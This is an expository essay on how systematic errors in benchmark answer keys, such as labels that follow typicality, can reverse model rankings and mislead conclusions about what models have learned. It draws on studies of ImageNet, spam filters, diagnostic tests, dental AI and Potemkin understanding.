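When two real models disagree, each will be right some of the time, so fewer errors in the key are enough to reverse their order. Suppose models A and B disagree on 200 of 1,000 items, with A right on 120 and B on 80, so A's true lead is 4 points. If the key is wrong on 30 of the items A gets right and 5 of the items B gets right, A matches the key on 90 + 5 = 95 of the 200 items and B matches it on 75 + 30 = 105. B then scores one point higher than A, although the key is right on 82.5% of the items where they disagree.

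More generally, let *u* be the number of wrong labels on disagreements that A gets right, and *v* the number on disagreements that B gets right. Each of the first kind takes a point from A and gives one to B, which moves the lead by two points. Each of the second kind does the opposite. On a test of *N* items,

observed lead = true lead − 2(*u* − *v*)/*N*.

Label errors that lower both models' scores equally do not change the gap between their scores, but errors caused by a tendency towards typicality favor a model that has the same tendency over one that does not.

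If a fraction *r* of the labels are wrong, *u* + *v* is at most *rN*, and so is the difference between *u* and *v*. By the formula, **a key with error rate *r* therefore moves the lead by at most 2*r***. If the observed lead is larger than 2*r*, the leading model is the better one. For example, if at most 3% of the labels are wrong, a lead of 7 points identifies the better model, but a lead of 4 points may not.

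In the 1,000-item example, the key is wrong on 14% of the items, and the lead falls from +20 points to −8. This 28-point change is the largest the limit allows, so no smaller limit would hold in every case.

The bound is most useful when the key is much more accurate than the models. But Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, describe labels from user feedback or third-party reviewers that have higher error rates than the best spam filters. Suppose two filters each misclassify 1% of messages and the labels are wrong on 2%. The filters can differ on at most 2% of the messages, because one of them must be wrong whenever they differ. The observed lead therefore can't exceed 2 points, and the bound requires a lead of more than 4. By the same reasoning, the bound can never settle a comparison between two models that are both at least as accurate as the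 key.

### More than two possible answers

If a test has three possible answers, such as triangle, quadrilateral or neither, two models can disagree and both be wrong. Let *p* be the fraction of the disagreement set on which the gold label matches the definition-follower's answer, and *q* the fraction on which it matches the prototype-mimic's. The definition-follower's lead becomes *s*(*p* − *q*), so it scores below the prototype-mimic when *q* is larger than *p*.

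So *q* no longer has to exceed one half. If *p* is 35%, *q* is 45% and the remaining 20% of labels match neither model, the definition-follower scores lower. But an inversion between these two models still requires more than half the labels to be wrong. In this example 65% are wrong, because the definition-follower is always right and only 35% of labels match its answers.

Random errors do less harm on items with more than two possible answers than on yes/no items, because many of the wrong labels match neither model's answer. If there are *K* possible answers, a fraction *e* of the labels are wrong, and each wrong answer is equally likely to replace the right one, the expected lead is multiplied by 1 − *eK*/(*K* − 1). With four answers and half of the labels wrong, a third of the lead survives, compared with none on yes/no items. Annotators who go by resemblance tend to choose the same answer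 as the prototype-mimic, so their errors are not spread evenly across the wrong answers.

The 2*r* bound still holds because correcting one label can at most take a point from one model and give it to the other. The lead changes by less if the wrong label matched neither model's answer.

### What changes when errors are not independent

Statisticians have studied imperfect answer keys mainly to estimate the true performance of a single classifier. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, assumed that the person labelling the test data makes mistakes at a known rate and that the classifier and the labeller are statistically independent. They calculated how many noisy test items are equivalent, on average, to one perfectly labelled item, and found that the number can be surprisingly low. By a rough calculation, if the classifier errs on 10%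 of items and the labeller on 5%, about 1.7 noisy items give as precise an estimate of the classifier's error rate as one clean item.

Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, explains that for two classes Lam and Stork related three quantities: the classifier's true error rate, the labeller's error rate, and the apparent error rate, which is how often the classifier disagrees with the labels. The relation is easy to derive when errors are independent. On a yes/no item, the classifier disagrees with the label when exactly one of them is wrong. With *t* for the true error rate, *r* for the labeller's and *a* for the apparent one, this gives

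*a* = *t*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *t*)*r*, and so *t* = (*a* − *r*)/(1 − 2*r*).

In the 1,000-item example, *r* and the definition-follower's apparent error rate are both 14%, so the formula correctly gives a true error rate of zero. The prototype-mimic has an apparent error rate of 6%, for which the formula gives an impossible −11%. The mimic's true error rate is 20%.

The formula fails for the prototype-mimic because its errors are not independent of the key's. It gets 200 items wrong. If the errors were independent, about 14% of those items, or 28, would have wrong labels, but 140 do. Most of the prototype-mimic's mistakes therefore match the key and count as correct.

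Lam and Stork also derived upper and lower bounds on the true error rate when the classifier and labeller are not independent. Counting alone shows that the true error rate must lie between the difference of *a* and *r* and their sum. This range is 8% to 20% for the prototype-mimic and 0% to 28% for the definition-follower. The ranges overlap, so an evaluator who knows only the two scores and the key's error rate cannot tell which model is better.

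Su notes that far fewer studies deal with noisy labels in testing than in training. He compares the problem to grading a multiple-choice quiz with answer keys from teaching assistants who have poor handwriting. The student's answers are also evidence of the right answers, so the best estimate of the grade uses both the student's answers and the keys. He assumes that the two are independent given the correct answer, so if the student and the assistants had all learned the same wrong rule, their agreement would wrongly count as evidence that they were right.

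### Results from diagnostic testing

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they evaluate a new test for a disease. They compare it with a reference test, which serves as the answer key but is often imperfect. They usually report the new test's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative.

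*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives a numerical example in which blood culture, the usual reference test for typhoid, is assumed to detect half of infected people and give no false positives. The example also assumes that 20% of patients have typhoid and that a new test has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%.

Out of 1,000 patients, 200 are infected and the culture finds 100 of them. If the new test's misses are unrelated to the culture's, it detects 80 of those 100, and its apparent sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. Storey and colleagues then supposed that the two tests tend to miss the same people, with a correlation of 0.4 among the infected. The new test still detects 160 of the 200 infected patients, so its true sensitivity is still 80%. But 96 of those 160 are now among the 100 that the culture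 found, which raises its apparent sensitivity to 96%.

The example becomes a comparison if we add a second new test. This test is better than the first, with a true sensitivity of 90% and the same specificity, and its errors are unrelated to the culture's.

| | True sensitivity | Apparent sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent specificity | True accuracy | Agreement with the culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
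| First test (misses the same people as the culture) | 80% | 96.0% | 90% | 84.0% | 88% | 85.2% |
| Second test (independent errors) | 90% | 90.0% | 90% | 81.1% | 90% | 82.0% |

The worse test appears better on every measure. This scoring inversion has nothing to do with typicality. It requires only a reference that misses certain cases and a test that misses the same ones. However, the figures are invented, and Storey and colleagues point out that the degree of correlation between real tests is largely unknown.

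*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* (Menten and Lesaffre, 2015) includes a simulation suggesting that an imperfect reference usually distorts comparisons less than it does here. In realistic settings, there was fairly little bias in the difference in sensitivity or specificity between two tests. Strong bias occurred only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's errors and the other test's errors were uncorrelated with them, as is the case for the prototype-mimic and the definition-follower.

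Menten and Lesaffre's data on two tests for visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, illustrate the milder case. When they treated the reference as perfect, the estimated specificities were about 76–79% for one test and 80–82% for the other. When they allowed for errors in the reference, the estimates rose to 90–91% and 93–94%. The gap between the tests was 1.5 to 5.3 points in the first analyses and about 3 points in the second, so the imperfect reference had distorted each test's estimated specificity far more than the difference between them.

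They also found that ratios of odds were more biased than simple differences, even with uncorrelated errors. For example, two models with true accuracies of 99% and 90% have odds of answering correctly of 99 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the ratio of their odds is 11. If 10% of the labels flip at random, their expected scores are 89.2% and 82%. The difference shrinks from 9 points to 7.2, while the ratio of odds falls from 11 to 1.8.

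A classifier that shares the reference's errors can score higher than a perfect one. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (2023), Foody simulated a classifier no more accurate than a coin toss and compared it with a reference that was wrong on 30% of cases, all of which the classifier also got wrong. The two agree on the 50% of cases that both get right and the 30% that both get wrong, so the classifier appears to be 80% accurate. A perfect classifier would score 70% against the same reference. An actual coin toss would score about 50%, because its errors would be unrelated to the reference's.

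Knowing how accurate the reference is does not solve the problem. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compared two formulas that use the reference's known accuracy to correct a test's apparent accuracy. When the test's errors were independent of the reference's, one formula gave accurate estimates over most of the range of disease prevalence. When the errors were dependent, both formulas performed poorly, especially if the dependence was more than slight. Even with independent errors, the better formula could give values above 100% or below zero when a disease was very rare or very common. An impossible result like the −11% above is therefore a reason to suspect that a model shares the key's errors, but not proof.

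### Labels written by other models

Dependent errors are a particular concern when developers use one language model to judge the answers of others. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) warn in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that the judge's biases, such as a tendency to favour its own output, can distort comparisons. A judge that relies on resemblance to typical examples would similarly favour any model that does the same.

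*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluation pipelines either treat a judge's outputs as the truth or apply rough corrections, which can make the results biased or unstable, especially when the judge is less reliable on some parts of the evaluation set than on others. Its method includes the judge's true and false positive rates in the estimate, and an extension allows these rates to vary between groups of items.

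In the 1,000-item example, the independence formula gave the prototype-mimic an impossible result when it used a single error rate of 14% for the whole key, but it gives correct results for the atypical items alone. The key's error rate on those items is 70%, and the apparent error rates are 70% for the definition-follower and 30% for the prototype-mimic. From these, the formula gives true error rates of 0% for the definition-follower and 100% for the prototype-mimic. It works because the prototype-mimic gets every atypical item wrong, whether or not the label is right, so its errors within that group don't depend on the key's. To use this correction, an evaluator would have to identify the atypical items and measure how often their labels contradict the definition.

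## Has it happened in real evaluation sets?

A search found no study that shows typicality causing a scoring inversion. Such a study would need gold labels that follow typicality, a definition that determines the right answers independently of those labels, and two models whose order reverses when they are scored by the definition instead of the labels. Several studies have one or two of these, and they give some idea of how readily models learn errors in the labels and how much this affects rankings.

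### Ratings that include typicality on purpose

The clearest example is *HyperLex* (Vulić, Gerz and colleagues, 2017), a set of 2,616 word pairs with human ratings, from 0 to 6, of the degree to which one thing is a type of another. By design, the ratings capture typicality as well as membership. Researchers score a system by how well its ranking of the pairs correlates with the human ranking. The correlation is 1 when the two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

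A system that outputs only whether the relation holds cannot reach a correlation of 1, because it gives every true pair the same rating. In an invented example, people rank ten animals, five of them fish, by how far each one is a type of fish. If all five fish rank above the other animals, a system that correctly answers "yes" or "no" for each animal gets a correlation of 0.87. If people rank the whale just above the seahorse, the system's correlation drops to 0.80, although all its answers are still correct. A system that copies this human ranking gets 1, but if it labelled its top five animals "fish", it would include the whale and leave out the seahorse.

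The two systems swap ranks depending on whether the answer key is the ratings or the yes/no relation. HyperLex is meant to measure graded judgements and does, so this isn't a fault in it. Its labels are descriptive, in Röttger and colleagues' terms, and would be a faulty answer key only for an evaluator who wanted to know which system had better learned what a fish is.

### Larger image models and wrong labels

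In the remaining cases, the people who studied the labels judged them mistaken, and some models make the same mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, with rates from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick sketches. Software first flagged labels to which a trained model gave a low probability. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a random sample of them in the two largest sets, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

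The most detailed results are for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Of its 50,000 validation images, 2,916 had a wrong label by this standard, and a majority of the workers agreed on a replacement for 1,428 of those. The researchers scored 34 existing models with the original and the corrected labels. The corrections left the ranking over the whole set largely unchanged but changed it drastically on those 1,428 images, where NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th and ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last to first.

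The choice of images guarantees part of this reversal. Every original label in the group is wrong, so no model can match both the original and the corrected label of an image. A model that matches more of the original labels therefore has fewer chances to match the corrected ones. On yes/no items the two rankings would be exact opposites. The result is still informative because the models that matched the wrong labels were mostly the larger ones that also did best on ImageNet as a whole. Random errors would not produce this pattern, because no model could predict which of 999 wrong labels a randomly mislabeled image would get. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn the annotators' systematic mistakes from the training data, or that developers may have tuned recent models to the original test labels. They did not separate the two explanations.

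This could reverse a ranking over a whole test set only if wrong labels are common enough. The researchers calculated what would happen if they removed correctly labelled images at random, raising the share of mislabelled ones. On the corrected labels, ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50, a larger model of the same family, when that share reaches about 9%. They had found a share of 2.9%, excluding images with no single clear answer. ResNet-50 stays ahead on the original labels throughout, so there is a scoring inversion above about 9%. For the two models to tie at 9%, ResNet-18's lead on the mislabelled images must be about ten times ResNet-50's lead on the others.

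ImageNet itself is probably below the crossing point. Experts examined a sample of images that the software had not flagged and found a problem with 16% of the labels, but most of those images fitted both candidate labels or neither. Only 3.2% had a clear replacement. Based on a rough calculation from the experts' figures, such errors affect between 5% and 6% of the images that have a single right answer. But the unflagged errors may affect models differently from the flagged ones, because software that compares labels with a model's predictions tends to miss errors that the model also makes.

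The study did not test whether the wrong labels followed typicality, and its corrected labels came from a vote, not a definition. In one case, the software wrongly flagged the label on an atypical airplane picture, taken from inside a cockpit, and the workers kept the label. If they had also gone by resemblance, they would have replaced a correct label with a typicality error.

### Spam filters that outperform their labels

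Cormack and Kołcz use an example to show how shared errors could reverse a ranking. Suppose one spam filter errs on 0.5% of messages and another on 1%, and 6% of the labels are wrong. The better filter will appear to err on between 5.5% and 6.5% of messages, depending on how many of its mistakes are also in the labels. The worse filter will appear to err on between 5% and 7%, so it can appear more accurate if it shares more of the labels' mistakes.

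The researchers could test this because they had two sets of labels for 80,476 messages. One set came from the organisers of a spam-filtering evaluation, who had applied a written definition of spam, and the other came from web users. The two sets disagreed on 6.9% of the messages. Of these studies, this one comes closest to having a definitional key and an everyday key for the same items. When the researchers ranked 17 filters by each key, using only messages on which a pair of filters disagreed, a few neighbouring filters swapped places, but none of the swaps was statistically significant.

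The results were less reassuring on another measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a filter gives a randomly chosen spam message a higher spam score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. The filter that came first in the rankings above was only around the middle on AUC with either key. When the researchers made a third key by combining the filters' answers, that filter came first on AUC too.

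This may be because AUC heavily penalises a filter for a confident, correct score when the label is wrong. If a filter gives a very high score to a spam message labelled legitimate in the key, nearly every other spam message ranks below it, and each of those pairs counts as a mistake. A filter that gives that message a less extreme score is penalised less. But the third key may also inflate the scores of the filters that produced it, and Cormack and Kołcz acknowledge that it could partly reflect "group think".

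They also concluded that their best filter was more accurate than the organisers' labels, but this depends on treating the majority opinion of web users as the truth. The filters had learned from web users' labels, so where users' idea of spam differs from the written definition, a filter that agrees with the users counts as correct. An evaluator who used the written definition as the standard could reach the opposite conclusion from the same data.

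### A model trained on annotators' mistakes

Researchers have also added human errors to a dataset deliberately to see how a model handles them. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, used 1,827 tweets in which experts had marked each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. Crowd workers had later labelled the same words, and their majority label differed from the experts' label about 20% of the time, so voting had evidently not removed these errors.

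The researchers replaced between 0% and 20% of the expert labels, in steps, with conflicting human ones, and made other versions with artificial errors. They trained a language model on each version, then scored it both on test labels with the same kind of errors, which an evaluator would normally see, and on the experts' labels.

With uniformly random errors, the model's score on the experts' labels stayed high even at high error rates. With the more challenging kinds of human error, that score fell steadily as the errors increased, while the score on the flawed labels appeared to rise. Human mistakes depend on the text, so a model can learn their pattern and be marked correct for repeating the mistakes. In an invented example, annotators who think of "text" as a noun might mark it as one even in "text me tonight", and a model trained on their labels would do the same.

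This supports the idea that a model can score higher by sharing its annotators' habits. It doesn't show one model overtaking another, because Chong and colleagues used a single type of model here and changed the training and test labels together. They also didn't examine whether the human errors favoured typical uses of a word, as the invented error does.

### Labels written with a model's suggestions

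A key can also share a model's errors because the model helped write it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowd workers to mark which of 20 themes appeared in each of 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York, mostly about health and COVID-19 vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme entered the key if at least three chose it. Some groups worked without model suggestions, while others first saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

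The researchers scored the models with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds the right themes without adding wrong ones. The same GPT-4 answers averaged .47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and .79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. For a theme about trust in community organisations, the score rose from .28 to .82. Llama's average rose from .44 to .79 against labels made with its own suggestions.

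The suggestions changed the answer key as well as the scores. People working alone found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four excerpts, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found it in 19. The share of workers who failed simple comprehension checks was no higher with suggestions than without, so inattention doesn't seem to be the reason.

The themes are matters of interpretation, and no definition settles which key was better. Some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been improvements. Schroeder and colleagues also scored only one model against each set of aided labels, the model whose suggestions had influenced them, so they did not test for a reversal. A reversal was possible because GPT-4 led Llama by only .03 on the unaided labels. Llama would come out ahead on a key made with its own suggestions if GPT-4 gained less than .32 from that key. GPT-4 would probably gain something,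 because the two models' answers resembled each other more than they resembled people's.

### Labels read from the same image

A model and a key can share errors when both rely on the same incomplete information, even if the model had no part in writing the key. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews AI systems that look for inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 of the 44 studies identified, the key was a person's reading of the same image that the system was given, and in one more the source of the key was unclear. The review is narrative, and Alkhattab and Bokhary don't claim that the proportion holds for the whole field.

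Dental X-rays miss much of this disease. In a study of human cadavers that compared images with tissue, a single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the affected roots, while a three-dimensional scan revealed 89%. X-rays tend to miss small lesions and those confined to the spongy interior of the bone. An answer key based on X-rays therefore leaves out real cases because they don't look like disease on the image. Of the errors described here, this is the most similar to rejecting an odd-looking triangle, although it comes from the limits of the image rather than a prototype in the annotator's mind.

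The review describes one commercial product family that different researchers scored against both kinds of key. It detected 92.3% of cases when the key came from people reading the same X-rays. When the key came from three-dimensional scans, which two specialists read without seeing its results, it detected 47.9% and clinicians detected 65.3%. The first study had only 60 teeth and the second 339, and they also differed in patients and design, so the choice of key may not explain the whole gap.

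Alkhattab and Bokhary also calculate how far a model's true sensitivity could fall below its reported sensitivity when X-ray readers supply the labels. If the readers detect 27% of cases and the model merely imitates them, a reported sensitivity of 90% corresponds to a true sensitivity of about 26%. They stress that this is a scenario and not a correction. A real model might find lesions that the readers missed, and the readers' labels alone can't show whether it did.

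A calculation extends their scenario to two models. Suppose 200 of 1,000 teeth are diseased, and the readers find 54 of them with no false alarms. One model copies the readers exactly. The other finds the same 54 plus 46 more, also with no false alarms.

| | Agreement with the readers | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the readers | 100% | 85.4% |
| Model that finds 46 more cases | 95.4% | 90.0% |

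The better model scores lower because the key counts its 46 extra detections as false alarms. Such a model is plausible, since the review cites work in which texture measurements picked out diseased areas that people reading the X-ray had missed. But no study in the review ranks two models by both keys on the same images.

### Is a wrong label equally bad for every model?

One could argue that wrong labels disturb rankings less than the error rate suggests, because they are wrong for every model. This argument matters for benchmarks such as *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether language models understand how a program's running time and memory use grow with the size of its input. Software produced the labels by running each program on larger and larger inputs and fitting curves to the measurements. In samples of 125, the labels matched a human reviewer's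 answer 84% of the time for running time and 82% for memory. The paper includes an analysis of how much an error rate of this size can affect comparisons between models.

By the bound derived earlier, an answer key that is wrong on 16% of items can change one model's lead over another in simple accuracy by up to 32 points. But the defence is correct if the errors are unrelated to how the models differ, because they then only shrink the expected lead. With 11 possible answers, as in the running-time test, and wrong labels spread evenly among them, a lead of 7 points would shrink to about 5.8.

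The ImageNet and spam filter results give it some empirical support. The larger image models shared the labels' mistakes, but correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 models, because few labels were wrong and the models differed on many other images. The spam filters ranked in nearly the same order under two answer keys that disagreed on 6.9% of messages.

The defence fails when one model makes the same mistakes as the answer key and the other does not. This could happen even without human annotators. Suppose software labels programs by how their measured running times grow with the number of items, *n*. Some programs take time proportional to *n* log *n*. Because log *n* only doubles between a thousand items and a million, their running times can look like a straight line over a limited range, and the software might label them "linear". A model that works out the right answer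 from the code would then score lower on these programs than one that guesses "linear" because so many programs are linear.

ImageNet and the email collection were also general samples. In a test set built around atypical items, labelling errors based on typicality fall on the same items where the models differ. Stable rankings on general test sets are therefore weak evidence that rankings on these specialised sets are stable too.

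### How close each study comes

| Study | Do the labels follow typicality? | What is the independent standard? | Does a ranking reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperLex | Yes, by design | The yes/no relation | In the invented fish example |
| Northcutt and colleagues | Not tested | Labels corrected by vote | On mislabelled images, and in simulated sets with more than about 9% of them |
| Cormack and Kołcz | Not tested | Organisers' labels, based on a written definition | No significant reversal when filters are compared in pairs |
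| Chong and colleagues | Not tested | Experts' labels | Not tested |
| Schroeder and colleagues | Not tested; they follow the model's suggestions | None | Not tested |
| Alkhattab and Bokhary | In part; they omit lesions that are hard to see | Three-dimensional scans or tissue | Not tested on the same images |

The dental labels come closest to meeting the first two requirements, and the ImageNet results come closest to meeting the third. The lack of a complete case is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because an evaluator can see an inversion only after making a second key and ranking the models again. When researchers made a second key for ImageNet, they used a majority vote, which would repeat any typicality error that most voters shared.

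## Which conclusions about what a model has learned go wrong?

Evaluators usually use a benchmark score to describe what a model has learned. If the gold labels follow typicality, that description can be wrong even if the score is calculated correctly. Evaluators can reach four false conclusions this way, each through reasoning that would be sound if the labels were correct. Researchers who look for concepts inside a model can make a related mistake. Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and blame the labels when a model really does judge by resemblance.

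### Mistaking one model for the other

In the earlier test of 1,000 items, the model that follows the definition matches the gold labels on every typical item but on only 30% of the 200 atypical ones, because the labels on the other 70% follow typicality. Guessing would match about 50% of the atypical labels. An evaluator who trusts the labels would naturally conclude, wrongly, that the model has learned what triangles usually look like but not the definition.

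Reading through the model's supposed mistakes may not help, because an evaluator who shares the annotators' prototype will tend to agree with their labels.

The second false conclusion is that the prototype-mimic has learned the definition. It never applies the definition, but it gets 70% on the atypical items. The false conclusion is especially persuasive because the evaluator included those items to rule out resemblance. With a correct key, a model that relied only on resemblance would get none of them right, so 70% seems to show that the model applies the definition most of the time.

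More items labelled by the same annotators would seem to confirm both conclusions. The mistake would show only when something other than those annotators determines the right answer. For example, if a developer chose the model that mimics the prototype for use in geometry software, it would reject thin triangles that the rest of the program must treat as triangles.

### Ability that appears to decline with scale

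The third false conclusion is that a model gets worse at the concept as it grows. Suppose a developer tests four sizes of a model which, from smallest to largest, apply the definition to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the atypical items. By the mixed-model formula derived earlier, their scores on those items against the gold labels are 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%.

A developer who acts on that conclusion might release the smallest model, which applies the definition least often. Or they might train the larger models on more examples with the same kind of labels, which would raise their scores by teaching them to judge by resemblance rather than by the definition.

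Flawed labels can also make models seem to improve when they haven't. In the ImageNet study, the models that matched the wrong labels were mostly the larger ones. If larger models learn annotators' habits more thoroughly, their scores on labels that follow typicality will rise even as they apply the definition less. Whether scores rise or fall with model size therefore doesn't show whether the labels are at fault.

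### A probe that finds typicality and reports the concept

Researchers also look for concepts inside models, often with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes an input. If a probe predicts "triangle" accurately, researchers may conclude that they have found where the model represents triangles.

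Suppose a model's activations contain two signals, one for whether a shape meets the definition of a triangle and one for how closely it resembles a typical triangle. On the 1,000 items, the first signal matches 86% of the gold labels and the second matches 94%, just as the two idealised models did. A probe trained to match the labels will therefore favour the second signal. Checking the probe on new items won't expose the problem if the same annotators labelled those too. The researchers would then report the typicality signal as the model's concept of a triangle, and might overlook the definitional signal.

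Correct labels do not by themselves prevent this. If every training item is typical, typicality and the definition both match every label, so the data cannot distinguish them. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the signal the probe found. A model could represent how typical a shape is and still classify every shape by the definition, much as a person can feel that 400 is more even than 798 and still classify both as even.

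There is some evidence that the two signals differ in real models. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) studied embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, from more than 40 language models. The researchers grouped 1,049 items by the similarity of their embeddings, without training probes, and compared the groups with 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. Agreement reached about 0.55 at the models' best layers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

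They also measured the similarity between the embeddings of each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared these similarities with people's typicality ratings. Most correlations were below 0.2. The layers that best separated the categories tracked typicality less well than the input layer did, so a probe's results may depend on the layer as well as on the labels.

One of the lists behind this benchmark includes "bat" as an atypical bird. A model that correctly separated bats from birds would therefore agree slightly less with the human categories. One item out of 1,049 hardly affects the result, but it shows that a list made to study typicality can be a questionable answer key for testing category membership.

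### Stating a definition but seeming unable to apply it

The fourth false conclusion, that the definition-follower knows the definition of a triangle but cannot apply it, comes from combining two tests. Both idealised models recite the definition correctly when asked, but the definition-follower then disagrees with most of the labels on atypical items. The prototype-mimic seems to apply the definition better, although it never uses it.

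Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for this gap between stating a definition and applying it in real models. Exams work for people, they observe, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks each relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if their interpretation is the correct one. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation differs from the correct one elsewhere.

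The researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then tested each model on the concepts it had defined correctly by asking it to classify examples, generate examples that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept.

The failure rate for classification was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is chance. Because the questions had two possible answers, this is double the share of answers that differed from the labels, about 27.5%. The rates for generation and editing were both 0.40 and were not doubled.

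A failure is a disagreement with *f*\* in the formal framework, but a disagreement with a label in the classification test. If a fraction *r* of the labels were wrong, a model with the correct interpretation would have a failure rate of 2*r* on the doubled scale. Wrong labels alone could explain the 0.55 failure rate only if more than a quarter of the labels were wrong, and there is no published evidence of that.

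### How the labels differ between domains

The concepts came from game theory, literary techniques and psychological biases. Mancoridis and colleagues obtained the classification labels differently in each.

For each game theory concept, the researchers used five true and five false examples written by economics PhD students they had recruited. They used the same numbers for each literary technique, such as haiku or slant rhyme, writing some examples themselves and taking others from recent poetry competitions. For psychological biases, they collected 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. They hired behavioural scientists through a freelancing site to judge whether each of two biases was present in a post. Three of them judged each case using a definition of the bias, and the majority answer became the label.

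Typicality can affect a benchmark differently depending on whether people write the examples or judge existing ones. A student who sets out to write a game with a dominant strategy starts from the label and builds the game to fit it. Typicality is more likely to influence which games the student thinks of, so the test might contain few atypical items but still have correct labels. The people who labelled the Reddit posts judged material that others had written for a different purpose, so resemblance to a typical case had more opportunity to affect the labels.

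The definitions of the biases also leave more cases undecided. The spotlight effect, for instance, is the tendency to overestimate how much other people notice you, but a reader can seldom tell from a Reddit post how much other people noticed. By the earlier criterion, some labels may be one of several acceptable answers, so a model that disagrees with them has not necessarily failed to apply the definition.

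The figures below are simple averages of the published results for the seven models. In the first and last columns, a value of 1 is chance level.

| Domain | Classification | Generation | Editing | Self-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Literary techniques | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Psychological biases | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Models disagreed with the classification labels least in game theory and most on psychological biases. We would expect this order if typicality had affected some of the labels, because the payoffs in a game determine whether a strategy is dominant and leave little room for an annotator's impressions. But Reddit posts may just be harder to classify than small games. The three domains differ in both difficulty and labelling method, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

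DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, is a clearer example of the same ambiguity. It had the lowest failure rate of the seven models in game theory (0.18) and tied for the highest on psychological biases (0.82). A model would produce this pattern if it applied definitions more strictly than the annotators did, but also if it was good at mathematics and bad at interpreting people's accounts of their relationships.

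For generation, the order of the domains is reversed, and game theory has by far the highest failure rate. Programs checked whether each game had the required properties, so no annotator's sense of a typical game could affect the result. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every time. Some of these failures may be due to the extra constraints rather than the concept itself. For example, one task required a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse.

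Readers can check some of the failures in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, an online copy of the data with individual items and answers. One task is about two people choosing how to dress for a date. If both dress up, John gets 2 and Alexa gets −3. The models had to turn this into a symmetric game, in which payoffs depend on the strategies and not on who plays them, so John and Alexa must get the same payoff when both dress up. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2-VL returned the game with its payoffs unchanged, which is wrong by the definition.

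Gemini's score on the same task is harder to explain. Its answer was marked incorrect, although it begins by giving John and Alexa equal payoffs in every outcome, which would make the game symmetric. The website abbreviates long answers, so the error may be in a later part that isn't shown, perhaps in a payoff table that the grading program needed. If the score is a mistake, typicality is an unlikely cause, because a program graded the answer.

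### Evidence that does not need a human key

The self-contradiction column in the table comes from a separate test, which Mancoridis and colleagues call incoherence. They asked a model to write an instance or a non-instance of a concept, then asked the same model, in a new query, whether its answer was an instance. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. If the definition settles the case, a model that contradicts itself must be wrong at least once, whatever any annotator thinks.

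However, consistency is not evidence that a model has learned the definition. The prototype-mimic would write typical triangles and classify them as triangles, so it would never contradict itself and would score a perfect 0. The models contradicted themselves least on psychological biases, where they disagreed most with the human labels. They may have interpreted the biases consistently but differently from the annotators, or the examples they wrote may just have been much clearer than the Reddit posts.

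An item on the Stanford page shows what such a test can miss. The item, evidently written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is meant to illustrate the pseudocertainty effect, the tendency to treat a conditional outcome as certain. Contestants choose between a 25% chance of winning $1,000 and a two-stage game with a 75% chance of reaching the second stage, where they are guaranteed the $1,000. The second option therefore offers a 75% chance of winning, and people without the bias would prefer it too. But according to the example, both options offer a 25% chance, so a preference for the second reveals the bias.

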